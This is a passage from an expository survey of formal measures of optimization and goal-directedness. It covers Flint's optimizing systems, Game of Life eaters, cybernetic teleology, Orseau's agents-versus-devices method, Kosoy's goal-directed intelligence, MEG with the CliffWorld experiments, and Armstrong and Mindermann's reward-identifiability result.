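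*Robust Constraint* tries to formalize a similar idea and makes two of these choices explicit. Its definition takes as inputs a number of time steps and a function that measures how optimized each state is.

### Craters, rockets and marbles

Altair's two examples, probes that roll to the bottom of a crater and a rocket that carries samples home, both fit Flint's definition, but different problems would stop them. In the introductory draft, Altair notes that the probes would reach the bottom almost regardless of what was inside them, whereas the rocket has to be extremely specific to get off the ground. A probe would still roll downhill with every wire cut, but a low wall would stop it. The rocket can correct its course after a gust of wind, but one cut wire might leave it on the launch pad.

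It isn't obvious which of them is more robust. Flint finds the same trade-off when he adds a robot to the ball in the valley, whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over barriers that would otherwise stop it. But many microscopic changes would break the robot, and flipping a sign in its code could make it push the ball to the highest point instead. Flint regards the ball alone as a weak optimizing system and the ball with the robot as a stronger one, with a continuous range in between.

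The crater's target is easy to identify because the probes all stop at the bottom. The rocket's target is harder to identify because a successful flight ends with both the samples on Earth and the fuel tanks empty. The tanks also end up empty if the rocket drifts off course or explodes at launch, so "empty tanks" has a larger basin than "samples on Earth". Altair doesn't have this problem, because Altair takes the ranking of outcomes as an input, and that ranking puts the samples first.

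A marble in a bowl counts as an optimizing system under Flint's definition, which many people find hard to accept. Dovetail's researchers mostly do accept it. They say that attractors are optimizers, though boring ones, and that agents are the more interesting class. This position is consistent, but it means that a target in Flint's sense need not be a goal. The marble's target is a regularity in its behavior, which we can predict from gravity and the shape of the bowl without assuming it has a goal.

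Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system because it grows toward its full size from a seed, a sapling or a stump, even though no part of it is in charge. He considers the universe as a whole an extremely weak one at best. It is heading for maximum disorder, but nearly all possible states are already close to that, so the target is almost as large as the basin. A capped bottle of water doesn't qualify, because the water stays where it is and a molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether Filan's liver optimizes his income, and compares this to asking whether a planet or its star orbits the other.

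The critical review of Flint's essay proposes the stricter condition that agents must also learn. On this view, an agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer thinks learning matters for AI risk, because a theory of dangerous optimization that left it out would also have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming.

Flint offers two further measures. *Duality* is how clearly we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change would give the system a different target while leaving it just as good at reaching one. Changing a few numbers in the rocket's computer might send it to the Moon, whereas moving the bottom of a crater takes a lot of digging.

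Retargetability probably comes closest to what people mean by having a goal. It can also help distinguish a target from a side effect. If you flip the sign in the robot's code, the ball goes to the top of the valley, but the motor gives off heat as before, which suggests that the heat is a side effect. However, to run this test, you have to be able to modify the robot and know what to change.

### Eaters and gliders

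In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried out Flint's ideas in Conway's Game of Life, a world simple enough to describe completely. It is an endless grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid, and patterns called eaters absorb gliders and then recover their own shape.

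In Conway's Game of Life, an eater is like a ball in a valley, because the grid ends up empty except for the eater no matter how many gliders are coming toward it. A glider is more like a satellite, because it doesn't return to its old path after something knocks it off course.

The rules determine everything that happens on the grid, so we can't ask what a pattern would do elsewhere until we have said what "elsewhere" means. Krakovna and Kumar define a way to insert a pattern *p* into a surrounding grid, or context, *c*. The pattern is *robust* for a target *P* within a set of contexts *C* if the grid reaches *P* from every one of them:

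$$\text{for every } c \in C \text{ there is an } n \text{ such that } f^{\,n}(c(p)) \in P$$

Here *c(p)* is the grid with the pattern inserted, and *f<sup>n</sup>* means applying the rules *n* times. Disturbances are part of the context, so to test whether an eater survives a collision at step 50, you include a glider that will reach it then.

This definition has two unknowns, the target and the set of contexts. If you supply the target, the rules determine the basin, the largest set of contexts from which the pattern reaches it. If you supply the contexts, you can look for the smallest target that the pattern reaches from all of them, which Krakovna and Kumar call the *minimal property*. They relate it to the goal a system appears to pursue in a given set of situations.

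For an eater with gliders approaching, the smallest target is a single grid that contains only the eater. For a motionless pattern among other motionless patterns, the smallest target contains a different grid for each context, so the range of possible grids hasn't narrowed. Once someone has fixed the contexts, we learn something about what the rules do by finding the target. But if we add contexts in which something smashes the eater, the smallest target has to include the wreckage.

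"Smallest" also needs a definition. Krakovna and Kumar consider counting the grids in a target, counting the live cells, measuring the rectangle around them, and using description length, but leave the choice open. These methods can rank targets differently. A target that consists of one jumbled grid contains fewer grids than "any grid with fewer than ten live cells", but it takes longer to describe.

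Without some limit on the target's size, the definition again allows trivial targets. For example, *P* could be the set of all grids that contain the pattern in its starting position. Every pattern reaches its own target of this kind at step zero, from every context.

Krakovna and Kumar discovered a less obvious case after publishing. They had counted the empty grid as an optimizing system because small groups of live cells die out and leave it empty again. But a lone cell dies just as reliably when added to an empty area of any other finite pattern. Every finite pattern would therefore have counted, so they withdrew the example. One commenter didn't mind that result. If two planets 20 light-years away are about to collide, they will crash whatever people do on Earth, so on this view the universe is an optimizing system for that crash.

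### Purpose as a final condition

In the 1940s, researchers were already defining purpose by where a system ends up. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying objects by their inputs and outputs alone. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

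Rosenblueth and colleagues first separate active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown stone. They call active behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense, but a clock isn't, because its orderly movement isn't directed to any final condition. A marble in a bowl presumably wouldn't be purposeful either, because its behaviour is passive.

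They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but argued that the purposes of voluntary acts are physiological facts. For example, someone who drinks a glass of water decides to bring it to their mouth, but doesn't choose which muscles to contract or in what order. This defence is odd because it relies on physiology, while their method leaves out what happens inside the object.

They also defined a narrower class of behaviour that depends on negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. A torpedo that keeps correcting its course belongs to this class, but a snake's strike at a frog doesn't, because it is too fast for the snake to correct on the way. But an observer must already know the goal to measure the remaining distance.

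The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly every part of the proposal in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). He pointed out that, under the proposed definition, even a motionless object "behaves" if other things move around it. He also objected that the proposal leaves "correlation" undefined. The word ordinarily means only that two things stand in some relation, and in that sense almost anything active has a purpose. For example, a firework that lands on a garage roof has reached a definite position in relation to the garage. Even a wind-up clock eventually stops, which looks very much like a final condition.

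Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper, including the statement that a system may reach a final condition. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes an example from their reply, in which a car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if the driver were a machine with suitable sense organs and controls.

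This is a good argument for describing people and machines in the same terms. But it doesn't help an observer discover a purpose, because we are told the purpose at the start of the example, and a bodyguard's car might follow the man in exactly the same way.

### Goals that aren't resting places

Some systems never reach their goals. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to carry a glass of water to their mouth. The hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. If the patient tries again, it will probably spill again. The system therefore settles into a state with water on the floor. The doctor knows the patient's purpose, having asked them to carry the glass, but an observer who took the final state as the target would get that purpose wrong.

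Other goals have no final state. Flint gives the example of a person who works to make money, since there is no highest possible bank balance, and he describes the target as a continuous gradient. We could turn it into a set by choosing a threshold, but choosing between £10,000 and £100,000 is like choosing between the middle 4 squares of the bowl and the middle 16.

States that a system only passes through cause a different problem. Every successful flight of Altair's rocket passes through the space between the planets, but getting there isn't the purpose of the flight. Krakovna and Kumar distinguish *achieving* a target, which means being in it at some point, from *fixing* it, which means eventually staying there. The space between the planets qualifies as a target if achieving is enough, but not if the system has to stay.

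But people also have goals they achieve in passing. A tourist goes to Paris to see the Eiffel Tower and then goes home to bed. If the target is where the tourist stays, it is the bed, whereas if passing through is enough, it could be the Eiffel Tower but also the metro station next to it. Krakovna and Kumar note that the two definitions agree if we enlarge a target to include everything that follows from it. The tourist's enlarged target would contain both the tower and the bed.

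Altair doesn't give a state any credit for leading to a better one. If the goal is to get samples to Earth, samples packed into a rocket on the launch pad are no more optimized than samples that blew up after launch, because neither set is on Earth. This rule keeps means separate from ends, but only someone who already has a ranking of states can apply it.

A goal can also consist of continual change. Flint allows for systems that end up in a loop, and includes every state in the loop in the target. Yudkowsky's population that keeps cycling through three gene variants could then count as an optimizing system if populations from outside the loop tended to enter it. But a set of states doesn't include their order, so walking clockwise round a lake every morning has the same target as walking counterclockwise. We can fix this by adding the direction of travel to the state. It is harder to define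 a target for an explorer who wants to be somewhere new every day, because the explorer aims not to settle anywhere. To describe that goal, we have to refer to the explorer's history as well as the current state.

When a system pursues a moving object, it helps to define the target as a relation between the two. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, and the chase could end anywhere in the garden, but the target is always "the cat has the mouse". Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition already allows for this, because it describes the final condition in relation to another object.

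Identifying the target is much harder when the agent's own goal changes. Suppose a robot's program tells it to keep a vase on a shelf until noon and on a table afterwards. Judged by where the vase settles, the target is the shelf in the morning and the table in the evening. Flint treats a change to a robot's memory as a disturbance that gives the system a new target. But this robot changes its own memory, which is part of the closed system, so over a whole day the shelf is only an intermediate state before the table.

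Krakovna and Kumar suspect it may be difficult for a system to be both robust and easy to retarget. A computer built out of Game of Life cells can produce many different results depending on its input, so it can't reliably produce one particular result when its surroundings can change that input. People are easy to retarget too. Someone sets off for the gym, gets a call from a friend, and spends the evening in the pub. If this happens every week, an observer who records only where the evenings end will predict the pub correctly but won't learn that the person set off for the gym.

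## How do measures of goal-directedness work when the utility function is unknown?

If someone sets off for the gym but ends up in the pub, their path is evidence of their original goal. An observer would have seen them walk steadily toward the gym until a phone call changed their plans. The person's whole policy would be even better evidence, because it also includes the route they would have taken if a street had been closed.

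In an example from Shah, two programs play tic-tac-toe with the same winning strategy. One works out each move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a table. They play identically until someone changes what counts as winning, after which only the first program still wins.

*Goal-directedness* is how well we can predict a policy by supposing that it pursues some utility function. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. He called this the *intentional stance*. The alternative is the physical stance, in which we predict the system's behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics.

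Shah's trivial utility function, which gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, predicts every policy perfectly. We can exclude it by penalizing complicated utility functions or by not letting utility depend on the system's own actions.

*Goals and short descriptions* explains why complexity is relevant. Suppose a robot can find the exit of a maze from any square. A table listing which of four directions it takes from each square needs 2 bits per square, or 200 bits for a maze of 100 squares and 20,000 bits for a maze of 10,000. "It goes to the exit" is equally short for both mazes. If a policy has no such pattern, any reward function that explains it will be about as long as the table, so we gain nothing by describing the policy in terms of a goal.

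A short description isn't enough, though. An agent that always takes action A is easy to describe but doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. The essay's author accepted this objection in the comments and added that such an agent does nothing to make sure it can still take action A when something goes wrong.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining the same behaviour. A *device* maps what a system has observed and done so far directly to its next action. An *agent* has a utility function and mostly takes the actions that maximise it.

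If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. For the neural network that chooses moves for the Go program AlphaGo, the goal is the simpler description, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and the network's mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

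To make the comparison exact, the observer gives every possible device a prior weight and calculates how probable that device makes the observed actions. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for all devices gives *M<sub>d</sub>*. The same calculation for agents gives *M<sub>g</sub>*. If the system was equally likely to be an agent or a device to begin with, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

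To get action probabilities from a utility function, the observer first works out which actions are best in each situation, given a model of the environment. Orseau and colleagues then assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, the observer averages over all values from 0 to 1.

Suppose each step has four possible moves, only one of which is best. If a system makes the best move at all ten steps, its sequence of moves has probability 1/11 under the right utility function. With one mistake at a particular step, the probability is 1/330. If moves were chosen at random, either sequence would have probability 1/1,048,576.

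The trivial utility function predicts the moves as well as the right one does. A simplicity prior excludes it by giving a utility function with an ℓ-bit description a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. If the trivial function contains a 200-bit list of moves, its weight is about 2<sup>−200</sup>. A device that contains the same list has about the same weight, so the trivial function provides no evidence that an agent made the moves.

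However, this prior also makes it hard to distinguish agents from devices. If every program counts as a device, one device reads in a utility function and computes the best actions. Its description is longer than the agent's only by the length of the planning program. If that program takes 20 bits, the odds in favour of an agent cannot exceed about a million to one, however long we watch. In a language with a built-in planner, the limit would be close to even odds.

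Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this effect by also penalizing devices for running time, because planning takes a lot of computation. But agents' planning is still not penalized, so everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on utility functions, such as 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup>. A 200-bit list of moves used as a goal would then get a 400-bit penalty, while the penalty for "win at Go" would still be small. The observer has to choose how heavy the penalty should be.

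The experiments are much simpler than the theory. A triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Devices choose each move based on the last move and what is directly in front of the triangle, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. There are only four possible goals, one for each balloon, all weighted equally. The trivial utility function is excluded here because it isn't one of the four.

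The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the observed moves, so lower is better. The unit is the *nat*, which equals 1.44 bits.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
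| Changes goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 nats means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The system that takes the slow route to the blue balloon also counts as an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would probably not get there.

The triangle that changes its goal is in the same position as the person who went to the pub. If agents must keep the same goal, the agent score is 92.14 and the device explanation scores better. Orseau and colleagues therefore allow a change of goal at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), which lowers the agent score to 30.30. They also calculate each goal's probability at every step. The observer becomes certain that the green balloon is the goal only after the triangle has entered the middle corridor.

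In the last row, the method gives a probability of 92% to a device, even though choosing each move at random scores 138.63, which is better than either explanation. This weakness arises because the method allows only agents and devices.

The results also depend on which goals are on the list. Orseau and colleagues think a rule about turning explains the wall-following triangle simply enough that there is no need to say it "wants to avoid walls", though they admit that description is tempting. They may be right, but the experiment didn't test this, because avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals. If it had been, the result might have been as close as it was for the thermostat.

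The method can identify which of the listed goals fits best, and whether that goal predicts more than a reactive rule does. The observer still has to supply the list, the boundary of the system, a model of its environment and an assumption about how the system makes mistakes. In theory the list could include every computable reward function, weighted by simplicity, but nobody could do the full calculation. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) points out that the published tests used only small grids.

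### When the policy is more complex than the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition in 2020 that also penalizes complicated goals. Kosoy asks how much harder the goal is to achieve than to state, rather than whether it explains the behaviour better than a device does.

The definition needs a measure of complexity, *C*, which is a weighted sum of a program's length, the logarithm of its running time and the memory it uses. It also needs the agent's beliefs about its environment, written as a prior ζ. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if there are some utility function *U* and some prior ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

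$$C(\pi') \;\ge\; C(U) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta) + g$$

"At least as well" means the expected utility is at least as high when ζ gives the probabilities. The middle term on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far the agent's beliefs are from ζ<sub>0</sub>, a standard prior that favours simple environments. Without this term, we could justify any policy by supposing that the agent believes every other action leads to disaster.

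Imagine a safe that opens with only one 100-bit key. A short rule can be used to check whether a key is correct, but it doesn't indicate how to find the correct one. Suppose the utility function "the safe is open", including the rule, has a complexity of 60 bits, and the agent's beliefs add 10. A policy can open the safe at the first attempt if it stores the key, which takes 100 bits. It could instead use the rule to search through all 2<sup>100</sup> keys beforehand, but the logarithm of the running time alone would then be about 100. If no simpler policy works, *g* is 100 − 60 − 10 = 30 bits.

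Now consider the trivial utility function. "Enter exactly this key" contains the key, so it takes about 100 bits as well, and nothing is left for *g*. The same thing happens with any policy. Since π does as well as itself, the inequality has to hold for π too:

$$g \;\le\; C(\pi) - C(U) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)$$

When *U* encodes π, *C(U)* is about the same as *C(π)*, so *g* is close to zero or negative. *g* is also low for the agent that always takes action A, because its policy is so simple that no utility function can be much simpler.

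A commenter objected that we can turn any policy into a reward function and back with a little extra code, which would mean that a policy can't be much more complex than its reward function. Kosoy replied that this is true only of reward functions made this way. Another reward function might be far simpler than the policy, and then the policy can have a high *g*.

Running time matters in the example of the safe because, if only description length counted, "try keys until the rule accepts one" would be a very short policy and *g* would be close to zero. Kosoy first thought that this would happen with every goal, but later realized that description length can be enough if the agent's prior covers all computable environments. No program can plan perfectly with such a prior, because the prior is uncomputable.

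Kosoy remarked that if we fix the utility function and the prior, *g* is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and 2<sup>−*C*</sup> as the baseline. This is because the total baseline probability of all policies that do at least as well as π is roughly that of the simplest one, so the negative base-2 logarithm of the total is roughly the simplest policy's complexity. In the example of the safe, this is 100 bits. Subtracting the 70 bits for the goal and the beliefs leaves 30, so *g* is a version of net bits for policies.

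Kosoy's baseline solves a remaining problem with net bits for outcomes. After 30 heads, "all heads" scored 25 net bits against a baseline of fair flips, although there was no good reason to say that the coin wanted anything. "Always land heads" is one of the simplest policies, so Kosoy's baseline gives it a high probability, and its *g* is close to zero.

A baseline that made all policies equally likely would bring the problem back. Suppose a program takes a million bits to describe and makes ten million yes-or-no decisions. Against that baseline, the target "act exactly like this program" would score ten million bits, and only one million would be subtracted for its description. A simplicity baseline gives the program's policy a probability of at least about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. The target can then score no more than about a million bits, and subtracting the length of its description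 leaves no more than about zero.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel later adapted the measure to agents that are part of the physical universe. They define an agent's intelligence relative to a baseline mixture of policies, a prior and a loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed). They suggest simplicity priors for both the baseline and the prior, but someone still has to supply the loss function before calculating the score.

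In the 2020 definition, searching for the highest *g* can yield both a utility function and a set of beliefs. The definition takes as given the language for descriptions and the relative weights of time, memory and program length. It also requires the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Kosoy's proposal didn't include experiments, and one open question was how much computation it would take to find *g*, even given the policy's program.

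### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. They start with a known utility function and ask how much it improves predictions of the system's behaviour, compared with guessing at random.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be to its left or to its right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes toward it with probability 0.8. We want to know how goal-directed the mouse is if getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1.

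First we need to know what behaviour the utility function predicts. A perfect mouse would always get the cheese, but a clumsy mouse can also have a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that a mouse could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. For a single decision *d* in situation *s*, these policies all have the form

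$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}}$$

The number β measures how rational the mouse is. At zero it moves at random, and as β rises it gets closer to always choosing the best action. (Cross and colleagues' Boltzmann optimizer has the same form if all outcomes are equally likely to begin with.)

Next we find the β that best predicts the actual mouse. The predicted probability of going toward the cheese has to be 0.8:

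$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}} = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{2\beta} = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

Finally, we compare this prediction with a random guess. The average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess it is ln ½ = −0.69. The difference is the mouse's MEG:

$$-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19 \text{ nats}$$

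A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. This equals 1 bit, compared with 0.28 bits for the other mouse.

For a series of decisions *D*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub> and so on, in situations *S*<sub>1</sub>, *S*<sub>2</sub> and so on, we add up the improvements:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(D_t\mid S_t) - \ln\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

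Here *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of options at step *t*. The value of an action also depends on later steps, where we assume the agent will be just as imperfect. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they provide more evidence. If we watch the 80% mouse in 100 separate trials, we can expect a score of about 19 nats, or odds of more than 200 million to 1 over random movement.

MEG gives no credit for luck on average. A mouse that moves at random gets the cheese half the time, so its expected optimization power is 0.5 bits, but its MEG is zero. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also has a MEG of 0.19, with a β of −0.69, whereas optimization power gives zero bits to an outcome at the bottom of the ranking. MacDermott and colleagues point out that MEG can instead be made negative for policies that do worse than chance.

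MEG also doesn't change if we multiply the utilities by a constant, because doubling the utilities halves the best β. If we fixed β at 1 instead of fitting it, the average logarithm of the prediction for the perfect mouse would be −0.13 with utilities of 1 and −1, and −0.018 with utilities of 2 and −2. The mouse would seem more goal-directed just because we had changed the units.

### Which variables can the goal depend on?

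If we don't know the utility function, we can choose a class of candidates and take the highest MEG that any of them achieves. In the mouse example, suppose we suspect only that the mouse cares about whether it gets the cheese. It could like getting the cheese, dislike it or not care, so there are effectively three candidates. The first two give the same score, and the sign of β shows whether the mouse goes toward the cheese or away from it.

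MacDermott and colleagues exclude the trivial utility function by restricting what utility can depend on. For instance, a utility function that depends only on states of the environment can't directly reward the policy's own actions. They mention a complexity penalty as an alternative, but MEG doesn't include one.

The choice of variables has a large effect on the scores. The table compares four mice in the same grid, with scores in nats.

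| Mouse | Whether it gets the cheese | Which side it ends up on | Where the cheese is and how the mouse moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column allows Shah's trivial utility function, so every deterministic mouse gets the maximum score, whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and say that for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces wouldn't be very informative.

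Leaving out the mouse's actions doesn't always solve the problem, because states can record actions. A mouse that always goes left will end up on the left, so it gets the maximum score in the middle column too. We could say that it likes being on the left, or that it always turns left. Both descriptions are so short that Orseau and colleagues' method would probably give a close result, as with the thermostat. Kosoy's *g* would be near zero because the policy is simple.

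We can also leave out a variable that matters. If we measured only where the mouse ends up, even a perfect cheese-seeker would score zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score may only mean that we left out a relevant variable.

### Walking along a cliff

To test the version with an unknown utility function, MacDermott and colleagues used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner. The top-row squares between them are a cliff. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent up one square in addition to its chosen move. The agent gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on each cliff square, and loses 1 on every other square.

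They calculated MEG once for this reward and once for an unknown utility function. For the unknown one, a small neural network gave each state a utility. The algorithm predicts what an imperfect agent with those utilities would do and compares the prediction with the observed policy. It then raises the utility of states the observed policy visits more often than predicted, lowers the utility of those it visits less often, adjusts β, and repeats.

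In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy except for a fraction ε of its moves, which it chose at random.

| ε | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the policy becomes more random. This is an important check on the fitted version, because it shows that even a quite flexible neural network, with 256 hidden units, could not represent a utility function over states that made random movement look purposeful.

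The top row is more surprising. The agent scores 37.8 for the actual reward when none of its moves are random, but it loses almost all of that score when a tenth of them are. This is probably because MEG's model treats mistakes that lose a lot of utility as much rarer than mistakes that lose little, whereas this agent is as likely to make a random move at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. A fitted utility function can partly compensate, for example by giving the cliff a smaller penalty. Orseau and colleagues' model would not have this problem, because it treats all mistakes as equally likely. The measured goal-directedness of an agent that makes mistakes therefore depends on which mistakes the model treats as likely.

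In the second experiment, the agent always followed the best policy, but the goal grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score for the actual reward falls by more than half as the goal grows from one square to three, then rises slightly at four. The fitted score hardly changes.

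MacDermott and colleagues explain the difference by where the agent goes. Even with four goal squares, the agent consistently heads for the nearest part of the goal, so a utility function that rewards only that part predicts its route better than the actual reward does. Fewer policies do well on this narrower goal, so doing well on it is stronger evidence of goal-directedness.

If we took the fitted utility function to be the agent's goal, we would conclude that the agent didn't care about the other goal squares, although each was worth the same 10 points. This is the same kind of mistake as choosing the smallest set of squares where a marble settles.

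One of the fitted scores must also be too low. With a single goal square, the actual reward scores 37.8 and the fitted utility only 34.3. If the network can represent the actual reward, the best fitted utility has to score at least as well. The algorithm adjusts the network step by step and can get stuck, so it gives only a lower bound. (The fitted score for one square also varied the most between runs, by about 2.6.)

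### Is there a fact about how goal-directed something is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such measures can't be objective, and much of their argument concerns MEG. They ask how to distinguish pursuing a goal from pursuing the same goal with an extra condition, such as winning a tennis match from winning it in under a certain number of minutes. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

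CliffWorld shows that this is a practical problem. MEG gives a higher score to the goal with the extra condition whenever the condition helps predict the behaviour. A complexity penalty would exclude long lists of conditions, but it would barely penalise "the nearest goal squares", which is only one word longer than "the goal squares".

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples seem less damaging. In one, the grid has no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, and a wandering mouse can't be told apart from one that is looking for it. In another, the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If all the mouse's choices lead to the same utility, the only policy that MEG predicts is random movement, and every mouse scores zero. They object that zero is then also the maximum score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. That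 is true, but zero is the right score for a measure of evidence, because the mouse's movements reveal nothing about whether it wants to reach the black hole.

A second mouse makes goal-directedness harder to measure. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The best move for each depends on how the other reasons, but MEG treats everything outside the agent as an environment with fixed probabilities. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that methods that allow for mutual influence quickly require too much computation.

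They conclude that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues might not strongly disagree, since Dennett's view already ties goals to useful predictions. But the fit is more than a matter of opinion, because once people agree on the variables, the class of utility functions and the model of mistakes, anyone can check that the 80% mouse scores 0.19 and a random mouse scores zero.

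### Beyond small grids

All three measures need more than a record of what happened. MEG doesn't require a written model of the environment, but the observer must be able to run other policies in it to find out what an agent with a given utility function would do. The score also applies only to situations the policy usually encounters. For example, two policies that differ only in their first move, turning left or right at the entrance to a building, would spend their time in different rooms and could get very different scores.

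*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists strong assumptions under which experiments on behaviour could identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to design new environments, and the agent must maximize its utility perfectly, even in environments it has never encountered. Language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

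Researchers can avoid searching for a language model's goal by assigning it one. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) give a model a task, like building a tower of a certain height from blocks. They compare its performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities, such as its ability to measure the blocks. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, however limited, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

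This separates effort from ability, which MEG doesn't do. But the observer has to specify the task, just as they had to specify the preference ordering for Yudkowsky's measure. If a model built its towers carelessly because it was pursuing another goal, it would get a low score, and the observer would still have to find out what that goal was.

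## Does behaviour determine one goal, and what other evidence helps?

A language model that builds a crooked tower may be trying to build a straight one and doing it badly, or it may be skilfully pursuing some other goal. Both explanations predict the same arrangement of blocks. Behaviour depends on an agent's goal and on how well the agent pursues it, so an observer who can adjust both can explain the same behaviour with many combinations of goal and skill.

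Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much. They explain a policy π by a *planner* *p* and a reward function *R*. The reward function gives a number for each action in each state. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and forgetfulness. A pair fits the behaviour if

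$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner returns π when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward. So even complete knowledge of a policy doesn't rule out any reward function.

Take the person who sets off for the gym every week and ends up in the pub. At least five pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans sensibly, but gives in when a friend calls | Getting fit |
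| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what this person does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what this person does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: does what this person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Treats rewards as penalties, but otherwise plans like the one in the top row | Getting unfit |

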